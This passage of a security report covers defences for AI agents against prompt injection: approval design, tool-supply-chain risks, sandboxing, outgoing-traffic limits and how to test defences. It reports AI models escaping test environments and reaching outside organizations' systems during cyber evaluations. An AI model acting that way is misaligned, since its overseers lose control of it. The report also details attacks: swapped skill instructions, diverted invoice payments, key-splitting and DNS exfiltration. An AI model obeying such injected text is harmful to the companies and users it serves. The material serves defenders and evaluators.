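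Zhou and Zhang describe several ways to ask the user for approval less often. Janus, a research system, applies the user's standing rules first and passes only the remaining tool calls to an assistant, which can consult the user. Prudentia steers the agent towards plans that need fewer approvals. Other systems predict the user's answer from past choices. Prediction may be good enough for sharing a calendar, but it is a poor way to approve payments because a thief's request will resemble those the user usually accepts.

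The approval request should show the clerk the supplier, amount and account from the company's own records, and the date the account was last changed. If it shows the agent's summary instead, the clerk may rely on an explanation the attacker wrote. Each approval should apply to one exact payment, as in Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw.

### Tools that change after someone approves them

Attackers can also target an agent through its tools. The model reads a description of each tool, so whoever writes the description can put instructions in the prompt without sending an email. Agents also install skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and sometimes code. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* notes that such add-ons run with the agent's own permissions. An attacker could therefore use a malicious calendar plug-in to try to make the invoice agent schedule a payment, even though the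 plug-in has no access of its own to the payments system.

There are too many agent tools for a company to review them all. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. They recommend requiring new approval whenever an agent gets a new tool or an existing tool's description changes, because either can expand what the agent does without changing the company's own code.

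A tool's publisher can sign each version of the tool's description, as in ETDI, a design that Zhou and Zhang describe. The agent's software can then reject a description that someone altered after approval. But a signature proves only who published the description and that nobody has changed it since, so a dishonest publisher can still sign a malicious tool's description.

The instructions a skill gives an agent can also change without any change to the package. The security startup AIR published a harmless fake skill that referred agents to an outside web page, then replaced the page after scanners had approved the skill. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that every scanner AIR tested had marked the skill safe. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this figure. The weakness itself is well established,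 because the security firm Trail of Bits had bypassed several skill scanners three weeks earlier. In separate research, seven major scanners all flagged the same item in fewer than one in 500 of the cases where at least one of them flagged it.

AIR launched in September 2026 with $50 million from investors led by Sequoia and Greenoaks. SiliconANGLE's *AIR Security launches with $50M to build a firewall for AI agents* (2026) describes a product that finds a company's agents, checks their skills, plug-ins and MCP servers, and checks them again when they change. According to AIR (2026), if an add-on turns out to be malicious, the security team can find every agent that depends on it and remove the add-on throughout the company. AIR also runs a marketplace of add-ons it has checked. It has more than 20 customers, about a quarter of them large companies.

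Checking tools repeatedly makes sense because they can change, and removing a bad add-on everywhere at once would save a security team a lot of work. AIR's published numbers don't show how accurate its checks are. AIR filters out about 27% of the add-ons it finds online, but doesn't report how many of those were dangerous or how many dangerous ones it missed. It also found more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that took instructions from unverified outside sources, though many of those sources may be ordinary documentation pages.

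An attacker could change a web page just after AIR checks it. AIR says it also screens instructions and data on their way to the agent. That should help, but it requires recognizing malicious text, which is as hard for AIR as for any other detector. Vetting a tool also can't make its results safe, because even a carefully reviewed email tool will pass an attacker's email to the agent.

A small company can get part of the benefit by allowing only a short list of add-ons, keeping them at fixed versions and storing its own copies of any instructions they refer to. It can also limit each add-on's access. SkillGuard, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, checks a skill's actions against its declared permissions as it runs. A skill for formatting invoices, for example, would have no permission to schedule payments, even if its instructions changed.

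### Where the least-privilege figure comes from

DataTribe's report for the second quarter of 2026 contains the most quoted evidence for limiting agents' access. According to Help Net Security's summary, least privilege "pushed security incident rates below 20%", from more than two thirds. These figures probably come from *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* by Teleport, which sells identity and access products. In that survey, 76% of organizations with over-privileged AI systems reported incidents, compared with 17% of those with least-privilege access.

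In December 2025, a research firm interviewed 205 infrastructure security leaders by telephone for Teleport, at organizations with from 500 to more than 10,000 employees. Teleport grouped the organizations by whether their AI systems had more access than needed, then compared how many in each group had experienced an AI-related incident.

The incident rates appear to include suspicions. Seventy percent of respondents said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same job would get. If they were the over-privileged group, the overall incident rate should be

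0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% ≈ 58%

That is almost the same as the 59% who reported a confirmed (35%) or suspected (24%) incident, and far above the confirmed rate alone. The least-privilege group would then contain about 60 organizations, roughly ten of which had a confirmed or suspected incident.

A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the survey shows only an association. Nobody restricted a set of agents and measured the effect, so "cut" and "pushed" wrongly imply causation. Organizations that give AI broad access may also use it for more tasks, which creates more opportunities for incidents. And a security chief may judge access to be too broad only because an incident happened.

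The survey's correlations do not establish causation. For example, organizations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, against 33% for the others, but this does not mean that lowering confidence would prevent incidents. Teleport declines to draw a causal conclusion from this difference, but calls the least-privilege result "your highest-ROI intervention".

The incidents reported in the survey may not have been prompt injections. The survey covered AI in infrastructure generally, including chat tools and automated compliance work, and respondents' most common worry was an AI system confidently making a wrong configuration change.

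The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Kiteworks' *AI Agent Funding Surge Exposes Unmanaged Identity Risks* presents the figure as a risk reduction that DataTribe measured, then recommends Kiteworks' own access controls. InfoQ (2026) repeated another Teleport finding, that heavy use of static credentials went with a "20% increase" in incident rates. The rate was 67% instead of 47%, an increase of 20 percentage points, or about 43%.

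Even without the survey, there is a strong reason to limit an agent's access. If the payments system blocks the invoice agent from editing the register, an injected instruction can't make the agent edit it. Nobody yet knows how many incidents this prevents at a typical company, and a buyer shouldn't use the difference between 76% and 17% as the expected saving in a budget request.

### Startups that sell agent identity

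The companies in this market mostly differ in which part of the procedure they began with:

- Teleport controls access to infrastructure such as servers and databases. It gives people, machines and agents cryptographic identities anchored in hardware, in place of passwords and keys that someone could steal.
- Akeyless comes from storing and issuing credentials, so it suits a company whose immediate problem is API keys scattered through its code.
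- ConductorOne comes from deciding and reviewing who may use which application, and is closer to the work of an auditor.
- Token Security concentrates on finding machine and agent identities, assigning an owner to each and removing those nobody needs.
- Oak manages access to applications.

Established companies sell similar products. Nancy Wang of the password manager company 1Password argues that each agent action should have its own short-lived identity, according to Biometric Update. Okta already manages employee logins for many large companies and can extend the same system to agents. Zorz reports that, by one count, identity was the most active part of the cybersecurity market in the third quarter of 2026, with 16 funding rounds and seven acquisitions. Larger companies have bought or agreed to buy several specialists, including Oasis, Permiso, Astrix, Apono and Cyata.

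Nearly all these vendors publish alarming surveys. In Akeyless' *2026 State of AI Agent Identity Security* (2026), 45% of 400 security and IT leaders said agents had already accessed data they shouldn't have. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 300 security executives, and fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were and what those agents could access. Such surveys are decent evidence of what worries security executives, but they don't test whether the sponsor's product reduces incidents.

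A buyer also risks choosing a format that other systems can't read. *AI Identity* reports that the lack of a standard way to record a chain of delegation is blocking adoption by large companies. The US standards agency NIST has a project on agent identity but was still asking for comments on it, according to NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In the meantime, the invoice agent's owner can ask a vendor to show a payment request reaching the company's actual payments system with the clerk's name, the agent's name and the limit intact. If that system accepts only a password, as many older ones do, the vendor's product has to keep the password from the agent and check the limits itself before forwarding the request.

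## Running agents in a sandbox

A narrow token limits what an agent can do in the payments system, but not on the computer where it runs. Coding agents put that computer at the most risk because they write and run programs. If a project's documentation contains an instruction to collect the passwords on a developer's laptop, a coding agent may need no extra permission to follow it, since programs that a developer starts can usually read the developer's files.

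A sandbox removes most of that access. It limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach, which other running programs it can interfere with, and which passwords and keys it can read. The agent may still follow an attacker's instructions, but it can do less harm.

### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

Programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files and send data. A container restricts what a program can see, but the program still shares the kernel with everything else on the machine. Ghosh (2026) warns in *Tracekit Box* that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects them all.

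gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the program and the real one. It handles most requests itself, so an attacker has to break it before attacking the real kernel. Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives each job a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the processor's hardware separates that machine from the rest. An attacker who takes over the inner kernel still has to escape the software that runs the virtual machine.

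*Agent Runtime Isolation* gives approximate figures for start-up time and memory:

| | Container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Weakest | Stronger | Strongest |
| Start-up | 10–50 ms | 100 ms | 125 ms |
| Extra memory | 10 MB | 20 MB | 5 MB |

The 5 MB doesn't include the kernel and programs inside the virtual machine, so Firecracker doesn't really need less memory than a container. gVisor also slows some work down. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes using gVisor with healthcare agents, reports that file reads were 20–40% slower and each new connection took 2–5 milliseconds longer. These delays matter little to an agent that waits a second or more for each answer from its model.

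Customers give up little speed for stronger isolation. The developer blog LogRocket timed several services from the request for a new sandbox to the first command running in it. E2B took 717 milliseconds with Firecracker, Daytona 742 with ordinary containers and Modal 2,437 with gVisor. Most of the wait apparently comes from something other than the isolation technology. E2B and Daytona charge the same rates for processors and memory, so Firecracker's stronger isolation costs E2B's customers nothing extra.

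The ranking in the table covers only these three technologies. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that Seatbelt, which enforces access rules inside the ordinary macOS kernel, is harder to compare with a virtual machine because the comparison depends on which attacks the customer expects. *Sandlock* (2026) describes an even lighter tool for very short jobs. It aims to start in under 10 milliseconds, because setting up a container can take disproportionately long for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds.

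### Four choices when setting up a sandbox

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to fix a failing test. Ghosh's Tracekit Box, a free system built on Firecracker, is a good example of the choices the company has to make:

1. **Which folders are visible.** Box copies in the project but leaves out its version history and files that usually hold credentials, such as private keys. The agent never gets access to the developer's other folders.
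2. **Which internet addresses are allowed.** Box's virtual machine has no network card, so every connection has to go through a program outside it. The company lists the addresses the job needs, such as the site that supplies Python packages. A request to any other address waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. Box always refuses the internal address from which a cloud machine can fetch its own credentials.
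3. **Where the secrets are.** The agent gets a placeholder instead of the real key. The outside program swaps in the key only when the agent contacts the one service it belongs to. An injected instruction can make the agent reveal the placeholder, which is useless elsewhere, but can still make it misuse that service.
4. **What disappears afterwards.** Changes outside the project folder exist only in memory and vanish with the virtual machine. Changes to the project come back as a list of edits, and a separate program allows or refuses each file.

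Many commercial services can instead pause a sandbox and resume it later. This avoids reinstalling software, but it also preserves any file an attacker planted, so a sandbox in which an agent has read text from strangers shouldn't be reused for an unrelated task. Someone also needs to review the agent's edits, because its code will eventually run outside the sandbox, where none of these limits apply.

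A company should test its sandbox settings as well as document them. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes sandboxes for training coding agents, notes that a model can switch off proxy settings stored where it can change them, so the network itself has to enforce the limit. Each of those sandboxes tries to reach the addresses that serve cloud credentials when it starts, and the run stops if one responds. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a more thorough test, which tries several ways around each restriction before the agent starts.

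Box passed all 13 of its own end-to-end checks in October 2026. Automated testing with malformed input had earlier found nine bugs, including one that could have sent a real key to the wrong site. Ghosh fixed them, but nobody has yet tested Box by instructing a capable agent to escape from it.

### Outgoing traffic

Of the four choices, the list of allowed addresses does the most to prevent data theft. A coding agent has to read the company's code, and it will probably also read some text written by strangers. The third part of Willison's lethal trifecta, a way to send data out, is therefore usually the easiest to remove.

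*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on a small open model by having it summarize web pages that contained an instruction to send a secret key to an outside server. The agent contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs, and in 95% of the successful attacks the summary gave the user no sign of the contact. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

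They then tried each defence in 30 runs. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web pages still let 67% of attacks through, and marking the page as untrusted data made no difference. A list of allowed addresses stopped every attack, although the agent tried to send the key every time.

The experiment favoured the attacker, because the model was weak and the key was already in its prompt. A leading 2026 model would probably follow the attacker's instructions less often. The list would have worked equally well with any model, since it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. But this was an easy test of the list, because the attacker's server was obviously not on it.

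An attacker can do better by sending data through a site on the list. Box controls which sites the agent contacts but not what it sends them. Ghosh gives the example of a service that downloads code packages from any address given in a request, which an agent could use to pass company data to a stranger. Inspecting the content has limits, because the agent can send data in pieces. When Lan and colleagues had the agent split the key into four pieces, the share of runs with sensitive data in the first request fell from 97% to 26%.

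A sandbox can also leak data through name lookups. Before connecting to a site, a computer looks up the site's numerical address in a directory service, DNS, and the lookup request can itself carry data. According to LogRocket, AWS promised that AgentCore's "Sandbox" mode had no outside access, but the mode allowed these lookups. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust used them to communicate with the sandbox, and its overly broad permissions let them read stored personal data and credentials. AWS first called this intended behaviour, then fixed it in April 2026. Firecracker, which isolates AgentCore's sandboxes, worked correctly throughout.

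Buyers therefore need to ask about network access separately from isolation. AWS's newer product, Lambda MicroVMs, allows outgoing internet connections by default, according to the blog KernelTalks. Researchers have also neglected controls on outgoing traffic. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey of research on coding agents' security, lists one paper in that category.

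### What sandbox companies charge

E2B, Daytona and Modal rent out sandboxes that a developer's program can create with a few lines of code. E2B lists Hugging Face, Meta and Manus on its pricing page. Daytona and Modal also rent graphics processors, which suits agents that train or run models. Blaxel and Vercel sell similar services, and Northflank can run sandboxes inside a customer's own cloud account.

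The table compares the price of an hour of continuous work in a sandbox with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory. The prices for E2B, Daytona, Modal and AWS are calculated from each company's published rates (E2B's are in *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?*), and those for Vercel and Blaxel from rates given by LogRocket. They exclude subscriptions and extra storage.

| Service | Isolation | Measured start-up | Price per hour | Charge while idle |
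|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Firecracker | 0.7 s | $0.17 | Full rate until paused |
| Daytona | Container by default | 0.7 s | $0.17 | Full rate until stopped |
| Blaxel | Small virtual machine | 2.8 s | $0.17 | No compute charge on standby |
| Modal | gVisor | 2.4 s | $0.24 | At least the reserved capacity |
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | Firecracker | Not measured | $0.25 | Full baseline rate until suspended |
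| Vercel | Firecracker | 1.9 s | $0.34 | Memory only |

Agents spend much of their time waiting for a model, so the last column can matter more than the hourly price. LogRocket calculated the monthly cost of 30,000 five-minute sessions that each use the processor for only 30 seconds. E2B and Daytona would each cost about $414 and Vercel $276, despite Vercel's higher rate. But for 50 sandboxes that stay ready all day and work for two hours of it, Vercel would cost about $3,800 and E2B $533.

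LogRocket also put Modal at $36 for the short sessions, which looks far too low. Modal charges for the capacity a sandbox reserves or the capacity it uses, whichever is higher, according to its *Sandbox resources and pricing*. A customer who reserved the full two processors and 4 GB of memory for all five minutes of each session would pay about $595. Reserving less would reduce the bill, but the customer should test a real workload before relying on either figure.

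These differences hardly matter for the invoice agent. If it ran for 20 minutes every working day, E2B's default sandbox would cost less than a dollar a month in usage. But E2B's Pro subscription has a base price of $150 a month, and its enterprise plan has a $3,000 minimum.

### Sandboxes from model makers and cloud companies

Many customers will get a sandbox without buying one separately. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs tasks by default in a sandbox without access to the computer's files or network, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). The same paper describes Claude Code as read-only until the user authorizes a change. That approval and Claude Code's newer default, auto mode, are permission checks that depend on a person or a model judging correctly, whereas a sandbox limits a command even if it was wrongly approved. Anthropic also offers sandbox-runtime, a tool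 that restricts a local agent's file access and filters its connections by address.

A company can also split an agent between two suppliers. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which Anthropic runs the model and the agent loop, and the tool calls run in the customer's AWS account. The customer decides what the sandbox contains and which systems it can reach. This keeps files and services under the customer's control, but text a tool returns to the model still goes to Anthropic.

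The large cloud companies now all sell similar sandboxes. Google's service uses gVisor, Microsoft's uses small virtual machines and Cloudflare's uses containers, according to InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026). AWS launched Lambda MicroVMs in June 2026. They can keep a session's memory and files for up to eight hours, and AWS estimates that one would cost $12.41 a month for a developer who uses it for two and a half hours each working day.

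The chief executive of Render, a hosting company, called AWS's launch "the first nail in the coffin of every sandbox-only startup", according to Noqta. Judging by price alone, that seems premature, because AWS charges about 50% more than E2B for the same hour. But the subscription fee for E2B's Pro plan cancels out its lower rate for customers who use fewer than about 1,700 hours a month, and a company already on AWS doesn't have to approve a new supplier. The startups still have an advantage with customers who need graphics processors or several clouds. AWS's product doesn't offer graphics processors or the common x86 type of processor, and it launched in only five regions.

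InfoQ also quotes a user who found MicroVMs more than nine times as expensive as the spot price of Fargate, AWS's container service. InfoQ attributes the premium partly to stronger isolation, but *SideKernel* says Fargate uses Firecracker too. Spot prices are also for spare capacity that AWS can take back, so most of the premium probably pays for guaranteed capacity and the ability to suspend and resume.

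### What isolation can't stop

A coding agent might read a project file containing a malicious instruction and try to upload the company's private code to an attacker's server. If that server isn't on the list of allowed addresses, the upload fails, even if the agent was completely fooled and no detector noticed the instruction.

The sandbox does not stop the invoice agent's diverted payment, because the agent makes it with a tool that the sandbox has to allow. A stronger virtual machine would not stop it either, so the company still needs the rule about registered accounts.

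If the invoice agent has only a few fixed tools and can't run code, putting it in a sandbox adds little protection. The company might do better to isolate the step of opening suppliers' spreadsheets and PDFs, because a malicious file can attack the program that opens it. A sandbox with no network access could open each file and return only the text. The text could still contain an injection, but the file couldn't take over the server that holds the payment credentials.

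### The July 2026 incidents

Isolation can fail. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that, in the Hugging Face break-in that had impressed investors, the models first left an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet in tests involving an outside company's environment and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems.

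Anthropic's incidents, like OpenAI's, did not involve prompt injection, because the models were pursuing the goals of their tests rather than instructions planted by an attacker. They were also running without some of the safeguards that customers' models have, on tasks that reward persistence in breaking into systems. An agent that pays invoices is much less likely to try to escape its sandbox.

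The incidents still give customers reason to be careful about isolation. OpenAI's case shows that very capable models can escape an environment that specialists designed to contain them. In Anthropic's case, somebody had left internet access open by mistake, so the models didn't need to break out. An ordinary company is more likely to make that kind of mistake than to face a new way of escaping a virtual machine. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) to "largely relying on a single layer of defense". A review of its internal tests also found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though without compromising outside systems.

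Anthropic now asks outside testers to block every connection except the one to the model, keep the model's access keys outside the sandbox, and check the configuration before every test. It also asks them to have the model look for a way out of the sandbox under close supervision. Most customers could do the first three, though they would have to allow a few more addresses for tools. They would also need an alert when an agent tries to reach a forbidden address, since Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion by the time OpenAI's team contacted it.

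A well-configured virtual machine should contain nearly any script that an injected instruction makes an agent run. There is much less evidence that it would contain a leading model that spent hours trying to escape. A company can limit the damage from an escape by keeping customer records and cloud passwords out of the sandbox.

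## Testing whether a defence works

A company can install a detector, a payment rule, a narrow token and a sandbox and still not know whether a supplier's email can make its agent pay a thief. To find out, somebody has to attack the agent. A useful test has six steps:

1. Write down which outcomes would count as harm, and how to check for each.
2. Attack the agent with the defence switched off.
3. Switch the defence on, give the agent ordinary work, and count unfinished tasks and false alarms.
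4. Run a fixed list of known attacks.
5. Have a person or a program revise the attacks in response to the results.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### Harmful outcomes and a baseline

For the invoice agent, harm might mean a payment to an account outside the supplier register, invoices emailed to a stranger, or a change to the register. Each leaves a record that ordinary code can check. The company needs copies of its inbox, accounts system and payments system, filled with invented suppliers, so that a successful attack moves no real money. After each run, a script compares the scheduled payments with the register. It should ignore the agent's summary, because an agent that has paid a thief will usually report that the invoice is settled.

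The script should also ignore alerts. *Your agent detected the attack and ran it anyway* (Churchill, 2026) describes HarnessRisk, a benchmark of 128 attacks on the software around an agent's model. Some configurations detected the attack in more than 90% of runs, but the attack still succeeded. The agents completed between 75% and 97.6% of their legitimate tasks, so someone who checked only task completion would have noticed very little.

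A baseline test without the defence shows how much of a good result comes from the model. When Ma and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack against undefended agents, it succeeded 58.6% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 0.3% of the time on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Nearly any product, even one that did nothing, would therefore get an excellent score on the Claude agent. A customer who uses Claude also learns little from a vendor's demonstration on GPT-4o-mini.

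### Ordinary work with the defence on

The agent should do the same tasks with and without the defence. Some test emails should be legitimate but resemble attacks, such as a real supplier's notice of a new bank account or a request to disregard last month's invoice. The company should count unfinished tasks, wrongly flagged emails and requests for human approval.

Small tests give noisy results. Ma and colleagues used 57 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, so one task changes the score by almost two percentage points. With Meta's Prompt Guard switched on, an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini completed four more tasks than without it. Removing text from an agent's inputs is unlikely to make it more capable, so the gain was probably chance. Running each task several times reduces the noise. Checking which tasks had different results also helps, because ten failures on the same supplier's emails are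 easier to fix than ten unrelated ones.

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the detector PIGuard reduced the number of completed tasks from 40 to 27, a loss of about a third, which is too large to be noise. It also reduced the number of successful adaptive attacks from seven to three, out of 389, but few companies would accept losing that much of an agent's useful work for that reduction.

A broken agent can also look secure, so an attack success rate means little without the utility measured in the same setup. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, agents protected by Protect AI's detector completed one task in 60.

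### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose the fixed list contains 300 attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate, p, could still be above zero. If the attacks are independent and equally likely to work, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attacks. So the test supports the claim that the rate is probably below 1%, but not that it is zero.

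A 1% rate is not very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table shows how the bound shrinks in longer tests.

| Attacks run, none successful | Upper 95% bound | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
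| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Running one injection 300 times doesn't count as 300 attacks, because it mostly measures that one injection.

More importantly, the bound applies only to attacks like those on the list. PIGuard stopped all 389 of Ma and colleagues' fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, which gives an upper bound of about 0.8% on the success rate. When they let the attacks adapt, 28.0% succeeded. All 389 fixed attacks used the same template, a note presented as an important message from the user, so PIGuard had to recognize only one kind of text. Testing more attacks from that list, however many, would not have revealed its weakness to different wording.

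### Ten defences against AutoDojo

The adaptive attacks came from AutoDojo, the benchmark that Ma and colleagues built. A language model receives some earlier injections and the number of times each one worked. It guesses why some failed and writes a new one, which the benchmark tries on the defended agent. This happens six times for each of the attacker's goals. The attacking model never receives the agent's reasoning or a detector's score. That is much less information than Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers, and closer to what a real attacker would have.

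Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five small or cheap models, using AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. They also tested every defence except CaMeL on two of the models, using AgentDyn's coding, shopping and everyday tasks. Among the defences, DataFilter is a language model that deletes injected instructions. DRIFT plans the agent's tool calls in advance and has a model judge departures from the plan. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive value came from untrusted content. The table gives the AgentDojo results for GPT-4o-mini.

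| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Success of the fixed attack | Success of AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| Prompt Guard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
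| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

AutoDojo sometimes does worse than the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues required it to produce new text, even when an old injection worked better. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the higher figure is the fairer estimate.

One attack that got past PIGuard is nearly the same as the invoice agent's diverted payment. The user asked the agent to pay a bill. The fixed attack added a paragraph of instructions to the bill, and PIGuard removed most of it. AutoDojo instead wrote a bill with a notice that the payment destination had changed. PIGuard passed it unaltered, and the agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled. Across the banking tasks, AutoDojo succeeded 56.3% of the time against PIGuard and 67.4% of the time against no defence. No banking attack got past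 CaMeL on any of the five models.

With Progent, the attack success rate stayed below 5% on the other four models. Utility fell by at most 7 percentage points on every model except DeepSeek-v4-Flash, where it fell by nearly 11. On AgentDyn, however, agents using Progent completed only four of 60 tasks with GPT-4o-mini and one of 60 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 28 and 22 without a defence. In LaunchSafe's smaller test, Progent also allowed few successful attacks but greatly reduced utility. Progent may therefore suit an agent with a narrow, repetitive job much better than a general assistant.

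The result may also slightly overstate Progent's security. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against a version of Progent that used a cheaper model to write its policies, then tested them on the final version, which used GPT-4o. They acknowledge that attacks developed against the final version might do better. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between defences aren't meaningful.

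ROPE had the best balance between completing tasks and blocking attacks on AgentDyn. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 26 of 60 tasks and let through 2.9% of AutoDojo's attacks. But several of the researchers who ran this test also invented ROPE, so an outside test would be stronger evidence. Their team also includes two of PIGuard's creators, which makes PIGuard's bad result easier to believe.

### Why vague requests are the most exposed

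Ma and colleagues also compared results for their three kinds of request: those that specify everything, those that leave only values open, and those that leave the action itself open, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list.

AutoDojo succeeded against GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard in 17.3% of cases when the user's request was fully specified, 31.1% when it left values open and 54.2% when it left the action open. If the user has told the agent to do whatever a list says, an attacker only needs to add a plausible item to the list. The item doesn't have to contradict the user or look like an instruction to an AI system, so there is nothing unusual for a detector to find.

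The last figure comes from only four different requests. AgentDyn has twelve that leave the action open, and its results are less consistent. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, AutoDojo succeeded 81.6% of the time when the request left the action open, 69.4% when it left only values open and 26.1% when it specified everything. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, requests that left only values open were the most vulnerable, with a 65.5% success rate compared with 52.6% for those that left the action open. Fully specified requests were the safest on both models, so that part of the finding is the most dependable.

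A company should therefore test the agent with the requests its employees actually type. The clerk's "pay the invoices that came in this week" gives none of the payment details, so a vendor's test that spells out each payment would make the agent look safer than it is.

### Nine ways to guard a secret

Longer tests can also reverse a result. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, in the standing instructions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of the model played a user trying to extract the secrets. It sent ten messages per round and reused the tactics that had come closest to working.

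Most of the defences looked strong after 25 rounds, but five failed later. A prompt with security rules at its start and end (a "sandwich") had by then leaked a fragment of its instructions in about one attack in 250, but it leaked its secrets in round 277. Screening the user's messages failed in round 39, written security rules in round 49, tags around the user's text in round 84, and a ranking of instructions by priority in round 247. The attacks usually extracted almost nothing for many rounds, then suddenly extracted nearly everything.

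Only the configurations with an output filter lasted all 500 rounds without a leak. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply that contains text from the standing instructions. Deep and colleagues repeated those tests and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, though they describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.

That perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter and the program that counted leaks both searched each reply for exact text. A reply that encoded the token or spelled it out letter by letter would have got past the filter without counting as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They do not report how many harmless replies the filter blocked.

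The other defences together did better than the headline result suggests. With every defence except the output filter switched on, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored above 0.10, and revealing even one secret scored 0.30. Judging by the scores, this configuration also protected all three secrets.

Six of the seven researchers work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and the paper's abstract recommends Swept AI's tools. The seventh has a University of Michigan address. Their advice to enforce limits in code agrees with the research on action rules, but they tested only whether a chatbot would reveal secrets to its own user. The tests did not involve making payments or reading emails from strangers. An output filter that searches for passwords would not stop a diverted payment. The equivalent check would be to compare the payment details with the supplier register.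 A company that deploys an agent can protect its secrets better by keeping them out of the prompt altogether, which Deep and colleagues also recommend.

### Testing again after a model change

A new model can change both how well a defence works and its cost. AutoDojo's attack success rate against PIGuard was 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini but 5.1% on GPT-5.4-mini and 10.5% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. New tools, new standing instructions and updates to the security product are also reasons to repeat the test.

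The company should save every injection that worked and run those first, because this takes minutes and catches old problems that have returned. It then needs to search for new attacks, since text developed against the old model may fail on the new one for reasons unrelated to security. The company should keep part of the test secret from whoever adjusts the defence. CrowdStrike's *Benchmaxxing* explains that a developer who keeps checking a public test and making changes will gradually fit the product to that test, even without training on it.

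The test also has to cover every model the agent might use. In September 2026, Straiker described a malicious code project that made Claude Code use the smaller Haiku model instead of Fable for its review, then tricked the agent into running malware. A test of Fable alone would have missed this attack.

### Straiker's 98.1%

Straiker's *Defend AI Runtime Security & Guardrails* advertises "98.1% detection accuracy". Accuracy normally means the share of all texts, harmful and harmless, that a detector classifies correctly. By that measure, a product that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate if 100 of a million tool results contain injections.

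Straiker's *Purpose-built for agentic AI security* instead describes the same 98.1% as the share of attacks caught, which is a more useful measure, and adds a false positive rate of 0.7%. If 100 of a million results contained injections, a detector with those rates would catch 98 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only 1.4% of its alarms would be real.

Straiker's description of its test set is less helpful, because it doesn't say how many samples there were. Human analysts confirmed the attacks, and the harmless samples came from real customer traffic, which is better than inventing both. The results are broken down by 13 techniques, such as role play and misspelled words, and 13 subjects, including drugs, profanity and bioweapons. Most of that is jailbreaking, so a detector could do very well on the test and still let through a prompt injection written as a polite notice about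 a supplier's new bank account.

Straiker did its own testing and names no outside tester. Straiker's *AI and Agentic Threat Detection* reports 98% accuracy for agents, with false positives and false negatives at 1% each. The page defines these as shares of the harmless and harmful cases, but that would make the accuracy 99%, so they are probably shares of all cases. The page puts the accuracy of Lakera, Noma and similar companies between 72.9% and 90.2%, citing a third party it doesn't name.

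In November 2026, Straiker published a newer result of 96.58% detection with 0.31% false positives. That is probably an improvement despite the lower detection rate, because in the same million results the product would miss one or two more attacks but raise about 3,900 fewer false alarms. None of these figures measures performance against an attacker who adapts, so a buyer should ask Straiker for the results of such a test on an agent like the buyer's own.

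### Startups that sell testing

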